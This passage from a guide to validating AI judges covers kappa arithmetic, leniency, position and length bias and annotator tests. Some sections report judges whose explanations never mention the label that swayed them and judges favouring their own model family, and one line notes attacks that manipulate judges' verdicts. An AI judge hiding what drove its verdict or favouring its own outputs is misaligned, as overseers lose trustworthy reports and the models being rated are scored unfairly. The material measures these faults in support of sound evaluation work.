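Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. Suppose a support manager and a judge score the same 100 transcripts.

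| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager passes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Manager fails | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the manager agree on 82 transcripts, so p_o is 0.82. By chance, both would pass a transcript 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9) and both would fail it 2 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.1), so p_e is 0.74. Kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.26, or 0.31. Their agreement is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect, mainly because the judge passed 14 of the 20 transcripts that the manager failed.

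Kappa depends on the mix of verdicts as well as on the judge. If the manager and the judge had each passed 50 of the 100 transcripts and still agreed on 82, p_e would be 0.5 and kappa 0.64. Kappas from samples with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, and publishing the full table of verdicts with the kappa helps.

### Judges that accept nearly everything

AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. Each model then judged whether the feedback from all 14 was valid. The judges recognised over 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

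The table below applies rates of 96 and 25 percent to 1,000 outputs.

| Good outputs | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of accepting everything | Kappa | Pass rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 88.9% | 90% | 0.25 | 93.9% |
| 700 | 74.7% | 70% | 0.26 | 89.7% |
| 500 | 60.5% | 50% | 0.21 | 85.5% |

When 900 outputs are good, the judge's accuracy of 89 percent looks respectable, although a program that accepted everything would do slightly better. When only half are good, the judge still passes 85.5 percent of all outputs. Kappa is low in every row, so it would have revealed the problem even on the easiest sample, though specificity would have revealed it more directly.

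Models that wrote good feedback weren't necessarily good at judging it. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback but recognised only 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the lowest rate of any model. Combining judges by majority vote lowered the largest error in a model's estimated score only from 17.6 to 14.8 percent, because most judges accepted the same invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least 4 of the 14 judges rejected lowered the error to 2.8 percent, and correcting for each judge's known error rates lowered it to 1.2 percent.

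### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

The large comparison by Norman and colleagues suggests that reusing a judge someone else has validated is risky, although it would save work. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models by nine providers. They used 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, labelled by human preference; 350 from JudgeBench, labelled by correctness; and 2,981 from RewardBench, which pairs preferred and rejected responses.

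A judge's rank depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Some of this movement is noise. The MT-Bench kappas range only from 0.376 to 0.511, so adjacent values differ by 0.007 on average, about half the sampling error for that number of pairs. The JudgeBench kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875, so the large differences there are real.

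The researchers also had most of the judges score the same pairs three to five times, and showed the pairs in both orders. In the table, repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs, where 1 is perfect. Position bias is the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that went to one position. The flip columns give the share of pairs on which the verdict changed when the two answers were swapped.

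| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flips, MT-Bench | Flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
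| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges on MT-Bench, but they also had the strongest position bias. Repeating a test therefore can't replace swapping the order of the answers.

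MiniMax M2.7 has a position bias close to zero, yet nearly a fifth of its MT-Bench verdicts changed with the order of the answers. Some flips favoured the first position and others the second, so they cancelled out in the average, and an evaluator needs to measure the flip rate as well as the bias.

The sizes of the biases are less certain than their ranking. Qwen's figure of 0.192 means that one position won about 69 percent of the time. But in a separate run, swapping the order changed 18.9 percent of verdicts, which implies a share of at most 59.5 percent, leaving ties aside. The difference between runs may explain part of this gap, and the treatment of ties may explain the rest.

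The difference in length between answers had almost no correlation with the verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). The study used a single prompt and didn't hold the quality of the answers constant, so it can't rule out a preference for padding. Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited reasoning in models that normally think before answering, and these models might judge better with it on.

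### How ties widened the gap on MT-Bench

The study's best-known result is a gap between exact agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. MT-Bench has three possible labels (A is better, B is better, or a tie), so random verdicts would agree about a third of the time.

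Correcting for chance can't fully explain the gap between an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is one third, agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77, and a kappa of 0.511 would require agreement of about 0.67. The rest of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

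The 2023 MT-Bench results allow a check that is missing from the paper. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time when ties were excluded and 66 percent when they were included. If chance agreement is one third, 66 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.49. That is 36 points below the 85 percent figure, which almost exactly matches the new gap.

Slightly more than half of the 34-point gap between Gemini's reported agreement (0.849, without ties) and its kappa (0.51, with ties) comes from the treatment of ties. If both statistics included ties, agreement would be about 0.67, which is 16 points above kappa. If both excluded them, there would be two labels and chance agreement would be about 0.5, so kappa would be 0.70, which is 15 points below agreement. The correction for chance accounts for the rest of the reported gap.

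This is an estimate, because the true chance level depends on how often people and judges call ties. Judges may rarely call them, as GPT-4.1 declared a tie on only 4.25 percent of single-turn questions in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025). If Gemini never declared a tie, agreement would fall from 0.849 to 0.67 if people called about a fifth of the MT-Bench pairs ties. That is plausible, since about a third of the comparisons between two people's votes in the 2023 data included at least one tie.

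RewardBench has two labels and no ties, and its figures are much more consistent with each other. If chance agreement were one half, Gemini's agreement of 0.956 would give a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.898. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. In the support manager's example, chance agreement was 74 percent when most verdicts were passes and 50 percent when passes and fails were equally common.

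In the 2023 data, two people agreed 63 percent of the time on the first part of the questions and 67 percent on the second, with ties included. If chance agreement is one third, these rates give kappas of about 0.45 and 0.5. Most of the 21 judges have kappas close to these, so on MT-Bench they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another.

### Comparing like with like

A kappa of 0.5 may be poor on one task and as good as a human rater's on another, so rules for accepting a judge usually compare its kappa with the agreement among the human raters. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) sets two such conditions. In this benchmark, models write a mission analysis, the step in which military staff define a problem before planning a response. A judge then marks each text pass or fail on every item of an expert rubric.

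Four trained planners independently graded 190 of these items, using the same information as the judge. To qualify, a judge had to meet two conditions. Its kappa with the planners' majority had to be at least as high as the planners' average kappa with one another, and its F1 on failed items had to be at least 0.80. F1 combines the share of the judge's fails that the planners also failed with the share of the planners' fails that the judge caught. The chosen judge, GPT-5.6, had a kappa of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.82, while the planners' average kappa was 0.43.

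The second condition is weaker than it looks. Where the planners had a majority, its verdict was fail on 66 percent of items, so a judge that failed every item would have an F1 of just under 0.80. The first condition would exclude that judge, because its kappa would be 0. On the most harmful kind of mistake, the planners' majority failed 91 percent of the items and the judge failed only 55 percent. There were only 22 such items, but an overall figure would have hidden the difference.

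The first condition has a different problem, which is that a majority is easier to agree with than an individual. Suppose half of the outputs are good and each rater is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Two raters then agree on 68 percent of the items, a kappa of 0.36. The majority of three raters is right about 90 percent of the time, and an equally accurate fourth rater agrees with it on 74 percent of the items, a kappa of 0.48. A judge only as accurate as one rater would therefore appear better than the raters if its agreement with the majority were compared with their agreement with one another.

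Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report fairer comparisons. They treated the judge as a fifth rater. They also left out one planner at a time and compared both that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. Philipp and colleagues did something similar with their ten physicians. The table shows these figures next to those from the less fair comparisons. It includes *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of English-teaching tasks.

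| Benchmark | What the judge and the people are compared with | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-Bench | Judge with the majority; planners with one another | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MA-Bench | Both with individual planners | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| MA-Bench | Both with the majority of three other planners | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| L2-Bench | Judge with the majority; teaching professionals with one another | 0.746 | 0.362 |
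| German clinical questions | Judge with the majority; physicians with one another | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| German clinical questions | Judge with the majority of all ten; each physician with the majority of the other nine | 0.694 | 0.709 |

On MA-Bench, the judge is well ahead of the planners in the first comparison and slightly behind them in the other two. It still falls within the range of the individual planners, so it grades roughly like one of the weaker members of the panel. In the clinical study, whether the judge is accepted depends on the comparison used. GPT-5.4 Mini had a kappa of 0.616 with the physicians' majority. It would pass if the threshold were the physicians' agreement with one another (0.612), but not if it were the agreement a typical physician reached (0.709).

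The L2-Bench figures look the most impressive but provide the least evidence about whether a judge can replace a person. The 0.362 is Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows for many raters and missing ratings, and Edgell and colleagues warn that the two numbers aren't comparable. The professionals agreed on 89.8 percent of verdicts, but an alpha of 0.362 implies that they would have agreed on about 84 percent by chance, as happens when roughly nine verdicts in ten are the same. The researchers also chose the judge partly by testing nine combinations of model and prompt against ratings from the same group of professionals, and a combination chosen this way usually does a little worse on new items.

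In one check worth copying, they had both people and the judge score the experts' own reference answers, which should meet almost every criterion. People marked only 80.9 percent of the criteria as met, and the judge marked 89.9 percent. Some of the criteria or reference answers must therefore be faulty, and improving the judge would not fix that.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a judge with a human rater. The tester leaves out one rater and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters. The test needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

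Suppose the retailer leaves out the first of its three raters and checks how well that rater and the judge each agree with the other two on 100 transcripts. They agree equally well on 68 transcripts, the rater does better on 20, and the judge does better on 12. The judge is at least as good as the rater on 80 transcripts, and the rater is at least as good as the judge on 88, so the judge is 8 percentage points behind.

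The test allows the judge to be somewhat worse than a person, since it costs much less. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 20 points when the raters are experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. The tester then checks whether the judge's shortfall is smaller than the margin by more than chance would explain. In the retailer's example, the judge passes with a margin of 20 points (p is about 0.02) but not with a margin of 10 (p is about 0.36). The tester repeats the comparison for each rater, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the judge if it passes against at least half of the raters.

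A pass therefore means that the judge is good enough given its price. Because the margin can decide the result, the retailer should fix it before seeing any data. A margin of 20 points for experts may suit a study of writing style, but it seems generous when a wrong verdict hides the fact that a customer lost money.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some prompt. On MT-Bench, no model with a basic prompt won against even one of the three experts. This doesn't prove that the judges were worse than people, because the test may have had too little data to detect a win. Each expert had rated only 82 items on average, and usually only two experts had rated the same one. Newer models may do better.

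The results also varied between criteria on the same dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The retailer should therefore test the judge separately on each criterion in its rubric. The judge might be able to replace a rater to check dates against the policy, but not to check whether the agent acknowledged the customer's problem.

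The original test works best when the same people rate the same items, which is hard to arrange in a large project. *AltRA-Test* (2026) doesn't require this. It repeatedly draws a sample of items with several human ratings for each, swaps one human rating for the judge's, and compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement in the all-human group. The judge passes if the swap doesn't make agreement meaningfully worse. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

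Neither version distinguishes between kinds of error, so a judge that wrongly passes ten bad conversations can score the same as one that wrongly fails ten good ones. The retailer needs a separate minimum for specificity, which should depend on how much harm a missed failure would do.

### When competent raters disagree

All of these tests use agreement among people as the standard, but even experts can disagree. Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge is unlikely to pass their test when the raters disagree, because the remaining raters give it no consistent target. An evaluator should find out why the raters disagree before blaming the judge.

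Some raters are stricter than others. When professionals rated the tasks and criteria in L2-Bench, stable differences in strictness accounted for 27 to 33 percent of the variation. Two raters may rank ten conversations in the same order and still disagree about which ones pass. They can often settle this by discussing a few borderline examples and agreeing on a threshold.

Other disagreements come from the limits of a rater's knowledge. Philipp and colleagues let the physicians abstain when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51 percent of all answers. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, never abstained on any of the 19,000 answers.

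A physician who is unsure can pass the case to a specialist, while the judge returns a verdict that looks like any other. The agreement figures leave out abstentions, so Gemini's kappa of 0.694 doesn't measure this difference. An evaluator can check the judge's verdicts on items where people abstained or split, and send such items to a person if the judge can't identify them. High agreement with physicians also doesn't make a judge neutral between models. The study found that four of the five models it could test rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

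Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, even when they understand the criterion and have the knowledge they need. Suppose six of the retailer's ten raters think it is fine for an agent to ask the customer to confirm an order number, and four consider it needless repetition. If 100 conversations contain such a request, the majority label is a pass for all 100, although the raters would pass 60 on average. A judge that always matched the majority label would get a perfect score in Calderon and colleagues' test, but its reports would omit the four raters' complaint.

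For a criterion like this, the retailer should keep the individual ratings instead of reducing them to one label. It can then compare the judge with each group separately and report that 60 percent of ratings were passes. Alternatively, it can adopt one view as policy and write that into the rubric. It should then test the judge again, because agreement with the old majority no longer counts as evidence.

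The disagreement may not affect the decision the evaluation is meant to inform. The three judges that graded the same MA-Bench texts agreed on only 80 to 85 percent of individual verdicts, but they ranked the ten models in nearly the same order. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with trained raters on 60 one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. The judge's scores for the five models followed the broad direction of the human scores but differed considerably in size. The researchers recommend using such a judge to rule out weak models and leaving the interpretation to people.

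The retailer can check this by ranking its two agents under the lenient view of repetition and again under the strict one. If the same agent wins both times, the retailer can choose it without deciding which view is right. If the retailer wants to publish the share of conversations that went well, it has to decide first, because that share differs between the two views.

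## Finding and measuring bias in a judge

Comparing a judge with human raters shows how often it is wrong, but usually not why. In the earlier example, the judge passed 14 of the 20 refund conversations that the support manager failed. It may have misread the policy or given credit for neat formatting and a confident tone. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges covers influences like these, including the length of an answer, the order of the options, grammar, formatting, and whether the answer came from a related model.

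In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish bias from error. They define bias as a systematic change in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, while the quality of the answers stays the same. Suppose an answer claims that the square root of 36 is 7 because 7 times 7 is 36. A judge that accepts this has made an error, probably because it can't do the arithmetic. If it rejects the claim but accepts it when an invented citation is added, it is biased.

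To test for bias under this definition, the evaluator changes only the feature in question, has the judge score the output again, and counts the verdicts that reverse. Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it compares the verdict with the one the judge would have given if that feature had been different.

Some verdicts will reverse even if the feature has no effect, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same outputs. The evaluator should therefore run the judge twice on the unchanged outputs as well. If 8 verdicts in 100 change between those two runs and 20 change after the rewrite, the feature probably accounts for about 12 of the 20. Someone also has to decide whether the feature should matter. Length may be irrelevant in a written chat, for example, but a customer on the telephone has to listen to the whole reply.

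### Swapping two answers

Position is the easiest feature to test, because swapping the order of two answers leaves their text unchanged. Suppose the retailer has 100 pairs of refund conversations, each with one conversation by version A of its agent and one by version B. The retailer shows each pair to the judge in both orders and doesn't allow ties.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
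| A wins both times | 45 |
| B wins both times | 25 |
| Whichever comes first wins both times | 24 |
| Whichever comes second wins both times | 6 |

The winner changes in 30 of the 100 pairs, so the flip rate is 30 percent. The first position wins once in each of the 70 stable pairs and twice in 24 of the 30 that flip, for a total of 118 of the 200 judgments. P(first wins) is therefore 0.59, 0.09 above the 0.5 expected without position bias.

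Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the second figure, as they did for MiniMax M2.7, but the figure shows how far off a single-order comparison would be on average. A would win 69 of these 100 pairs if it always came first but only 51 if it always came second, in which case the retailer might conclude that the two versions were equally good.

### Twelve biases in eighteen judges

Other features are harder to change cleanly, because changing them means rewriting the answer. Zhou and colleagues did this for JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of 12 biases, starting from pairs in which people had marked one answer as better. To test for a preference for citations, for example, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each pair so that the worse answer cited an authority and the better one didn't. To test for deference to a majority, they left both answers alone and added a sentence claiming that most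 people preferred the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rechecked the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped any in which the worse answer no longer looked worse. This left between 291 and 500 pairs for each bias.

Their main measure is the share of correct verdicts that turn wrong after the change. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and then gets 12 of those 80 wrong, its rate is 15 percent. Pairs it misjudged from the start don't count, which helps separate bias from lack of ability.

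The table shows 6 of the 18 judges. Accuracy after the change comes from the study's counts of verdicts that moved in each direction.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct verdicts turned wrong, all biases | Length | Attractive formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 81.8% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 79.3% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
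| Kimi K2 | 80.4% | 78.2% | 12.4% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.8% | 65.5% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 47.6% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained as a judge | 66.1% | 46.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% |

For the better judges, the main measure probably exaggerates the bias. Claude changed 384 verdicts from correct to wrong, but also 291 from wrong to correct. Ordinary inconsistency would change about as many verdicts in each direction, so it may account for much of Claude's 10.2 percent on this measure. Claude's accuracy fell by only two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from correct to wrong and only 118 from wrong to correct, an imbalance that inconsistency can't explain. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier.

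A judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to its bias. Zhou and colleagues also tested reward models, which return only a score and which developers use to train other models. Two of them, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, had accuracies of 83.0 and 83.1 percent before the change. After the change, one misjudged 11.4 percent of the pairs it had previously judged correctly, and the other misjudged 23.3 percent.

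The position test shows how a fixed order can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The better answer came first in every original pair, and Qwen 3 8B got 86.4 percent of them right. It gave the right verdict in both orders on only about 47 percent of the pairs.

The results on gender and race are harder to interpret. The researchers added a sentence to the better answer stating its writer's gender or race, and in the race test one reward model then got wrong 55.0 percent of the verdicts it had previously got right. But the other answer had no such sentence, so a judge that marked down any irrelevant opening sentence would get a similar result. Adding a sentence stating a different gender or race to each answer, then swapping the sentences, would distinguish bias about gender or race from a general penalty for irrelevant sentences.

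### Biases missing from the list

A benchmark that tests for 12 known biases can't detect others. *Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, looks for new ones with a method called HuB-J, which searches cases where the judge and people disagree for features that could explain the judge's different choice. It then takes cases where they agree, changes one feature at a time and counts how often the judge's choice reverses. Because the judge and people agreed before the change, each reversal moves the judge away from a verdict that people endorsed.

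*GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, published by EconoTimes, describes a study that used 1,830 unanimous mismatches between human and model judgments, from five public datasets, to measure the effect of five features of presentation. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6 percent of verdicts on average across judges, and 39.4 percent for GPT-4o. The averages for the other features were 19.6 percent for a focus on implementation, 15.4 for a professional tone, 8.3 for technical jargon and 7.9 for a narrative structure. The mean of the five is 16 percent, so the figure for lists shouldn't be used to represent presentation in general.

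Some of these reversals may be reasonable. A comprehensive list can cover points that the original prose left out, and a focus on implementation helps a reader who asked how to do something. Where the judges disagreed with people about a feature, their preference is more likely to be a real bias, but the disagreement doesn't show whether a particular rewrite left the quality unchanged. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* also found a bias toward formatting. Across the five judges it tested, most of the style preference was for markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) over plain prose. The style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was never above 0.04.

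*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for biases with a second language model, called the teacher. The search starts with a list of seven known biases. The teacher works one of them into the worse answer of each pair, and the judge under test picks a winner and explains its choice. When the judge picks the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further. The teacher reads these explanations, names any new bias it finds and merges duplicates. To confirm a candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in JudgeBench, whose labels record correctness, to appeal to that bias. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the list and the search starts again, for at most four rounds.

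The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These include preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. Adding the confirmed biases raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 points in mathematics, where the judges had initially made the fewest errors.

The counts are probably too high, because the method confirms a candidate bias after any increase in the error rate. Even a rewrite with no systematic effect would raise the error rate about half the time, through random changes in verdicts. A team using such a list should retest each bias on new pairs and keep those with a clear effect. The method can still suggest biases that nobody had thought to test. Lai and colleagues also used it to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder version of JudgeBench, on which four of five stronger models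 did no better than guessing.

### Explanations that omit the cue

BiasScope searches a judge's explanations for clues to its biases, and an evaluator might also look for bias by reading them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanations mention what influenced the verdict. They gave six judges pairs of answers with an invented label after each answer, such as a note that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. They then swapped the labels without changing the answers. For each kind of label, they used 100 pairs of factual explanations and 100 pairs of creative texts.

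The shift in the table is the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge picked the first answer. The share of verdicts that reversed is at least that large, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The mention rate is the share of all the judge's explanations that referred to the label.

| Label and material | Judge | Shift | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950, factual | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
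| 2025 or 1950, factual | Qwen 3 235B | 32 | 57% |
| 2025 or 1950, creative | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author, creative | Qwen 3 235B | 74 | 13% |
| Black or white author, factual | Qwen 3 235B | −3 | 46% |

The date changed Claude 3 Haiku's choice on at least 71 of 100 creative pairs but never appeared in its explanations. The author's ethnicity appeared in nearly half of Qwen's explanations, although the label had almost no effect on its choices. Someone who relied on the explanations would therefore miss Haiku's date bias and wrongly suspect Qwen of ethnic bias. The swapped labels also give a clearer result on gender than the added sentences in JudgeBiasBench. Switching "male" and "female" moved the judges' choices by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction.

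Giving the date some weight may be reasonable on factual questions, since old science may be out of date, but there is less reason to do so for a short story. The required reply format also put the choice before the reason, so the judges explained their choices only after making them. A judge that reasons first might mention the labels more often, though it might also omit them. The six models are from 2025 or earlier.

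People may choose a label deliberately to sway a judge, and *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reviews attacks that manipulate judges' verdicts.

### Why studies disagree about length

The early work on MT-Bench reported that judges prefer longer answers, and o4-mini's results on JudgeBiasBench are consistent with this. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts. Some judges seem to prefer shorter answers. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring length bias in two different ways.

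One way to look for length bias is to check whether winning answers are longer than losing ones, using the answers as models wrote them. Fronset's *Judge Length Bias Flips Direction Between Similar Tasks* does this for a commercial benchmark. The winning answers were shorter in 17 of 22 content tasks and longer in the other 5. In newsletter copy, winners averaged 627 tokens and losers 1,368. In executive summaries, winners averaged 3,287 and losers 2,698. The direction differed even between similar tasks, with judges choosing longer answers for short promotional posts but shorter ones for promotional messages on the social network X.

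What Fronset calls a length bias may have other causes, because natural answers differ in more than length. A long newsletter may lose because it rambles, and a long summary may win because it covers more. The token counts may also include text that the judge never saw. Winning messages for X averaged 2,471 tokens, far more than a single message needs, so the count may cover several messages or the writing model's hidden reasoning.

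A correlation can also hide a real bias. Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 60. A judge gets every pair right except 10, where length sways it toward the longer, worse answer. It therefore picks the longer answer 50 times. The correlation between length and winning is zero, so the judge looks neutral, although length caused ten wrong verdicts.

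The other way is to lengthen an answer without adding anything useful and judge the pair again. In Soumik's controlled pairs, Llama, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash preferred the longer version, with scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral, at −0.04. When the shorter version was cut off partway, all five judges, including Claude, chose the complete one in 88 to 100 percent of pairs.

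GPT-4o's neutral score could be compatible with the result in *Auditing the Judge*, where 36.6 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts reversed when the length of the answers changed. If 18 verdicts in 100 moved towards longer answers and 18 towards shorter ones, the reversal rate would be 36 percent and the net preference zero. The two studies also used different answers and rewrites, and some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

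A controlled rewrite is the better test of whether length itself affects a judge's verdicts. Someone still has to read a sample of the rewrites, because an added sentence can clarify an answer or obscure its main point, and a judge should take either into account. For the retailer, the most useful test would be to add polite filler to refund replies the judge has already scored and check whether any verdict changes.

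### When a judge prefers its own answers

Self-preference is harder to measure, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Suppose a model wrote the better answer in 70 of 100 pairs and, as judge, picks its own answer in 75. Only the five-point difference could be a net effect of bias. To measure that effect, a study has to hold answer quality fixed.

Objective criteria are the most direct way to measure self-preference. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work by Pombal and colleagues in which judges favoured their own model family even when the criteria were fully objective. The judges marked wrong answers as satisfactory at rates of up to 50 percent. The evidence for self-preference is how far a judge's rate for its own family exceeds its rate for other families' wrong answers, since a judge that accepted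 half of all wrong answers would just be lenient.

For open questions with no right answer, a judge's bias can be measured against the judgments of other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 as reference judges. Philipp and colleagues did much the same with unrelated models in their clinical study. The reference judges can also have biases, such as a shared preference for confident answers.

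*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 everyday prompts, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

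Each model then judged pairs of equal answers, one its own and one by another model. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a choice only if the model chose its own answer both times. They needed a baseline, because a judge whose choice often changes with the order will rarely choose any answer twice. To get one, they gave the judge pairs of equal answers by two other models, picked one of the two as the target, and counted how often the judge chose it in both orders. Self-preference is the rate for the judge's own answers minus the rate for the targets.

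| Judge | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose the target in both orders | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | 30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | 15.2 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 (0324) | 39.5% | 37.1% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

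Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed a bias close to zero. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will favour its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would probably underrate its own answers if it had to compare them with other models'. Stronger models weren't reliably fairer judges.

The zero for Llama 3.2 3B does not show that it is fair, because nearly all of its choices depended on position. It gave the same verdict in both orders on about 1.4 percent of pairs, compared with about 84 percent for Claude. Since the choice of target is arbitrary, the baseline is about half the share of pairs on which a judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Yang and colleagues check for judges like this Llama separately, by testing whether each judge can pick the better of two answers whose scores differ by at least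 2.5 points.

The same arithmetic shows that the baseline does not remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. An arbitrary target benefits from such a preference as often as it suffers, so the preference largely cancels out in the baseline. If LongCat prefers bullet points and also writes in bullet points, its whole preference for that style counts as self-preference. On a leaderboard judged by LongCat, its answers would gain the same advantage whether it favours them for their style or because they are its own. But if style is the cause, another judge with the same preference would favour LongCat just as much.

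Equal scores don't guarantee equal quality either. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, more than twice the tolerance for calling two answers equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, with a focus on difficult cases, into groups of similar quality, and their groups matched the automatic method on 79.8 percent of pairs. This agreement is decent support for the overall pattern, but the breakdown by task is less convincing. One Qwen model has self-preference scores of 34, 47 and 54 points on the three main task types, which make up 86 percent of the prompts, but an overall score of only 12.

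*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) found a much weaker preference. In this experiment, models with different trained characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Judges were no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own model family.

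These results are compatible with large differences in Yang and colleagues' test, because a forced choice between near-equals magnifies a small preference. If a judge gives its own answers an extra 0.1 on a ten-point scale, the average score barely moves, but every pair that would otherwise tie can be decided by it. The effect on a whole evaluation depends on how many pairs are that close. If 30 percent were, LongCat's 31 points would add about 9 points to its win rate. A change of character could also matter without any self-preference. A judge that took half a point off every story would not change the ranking, but it would fail more stories at a fixed pass mark.

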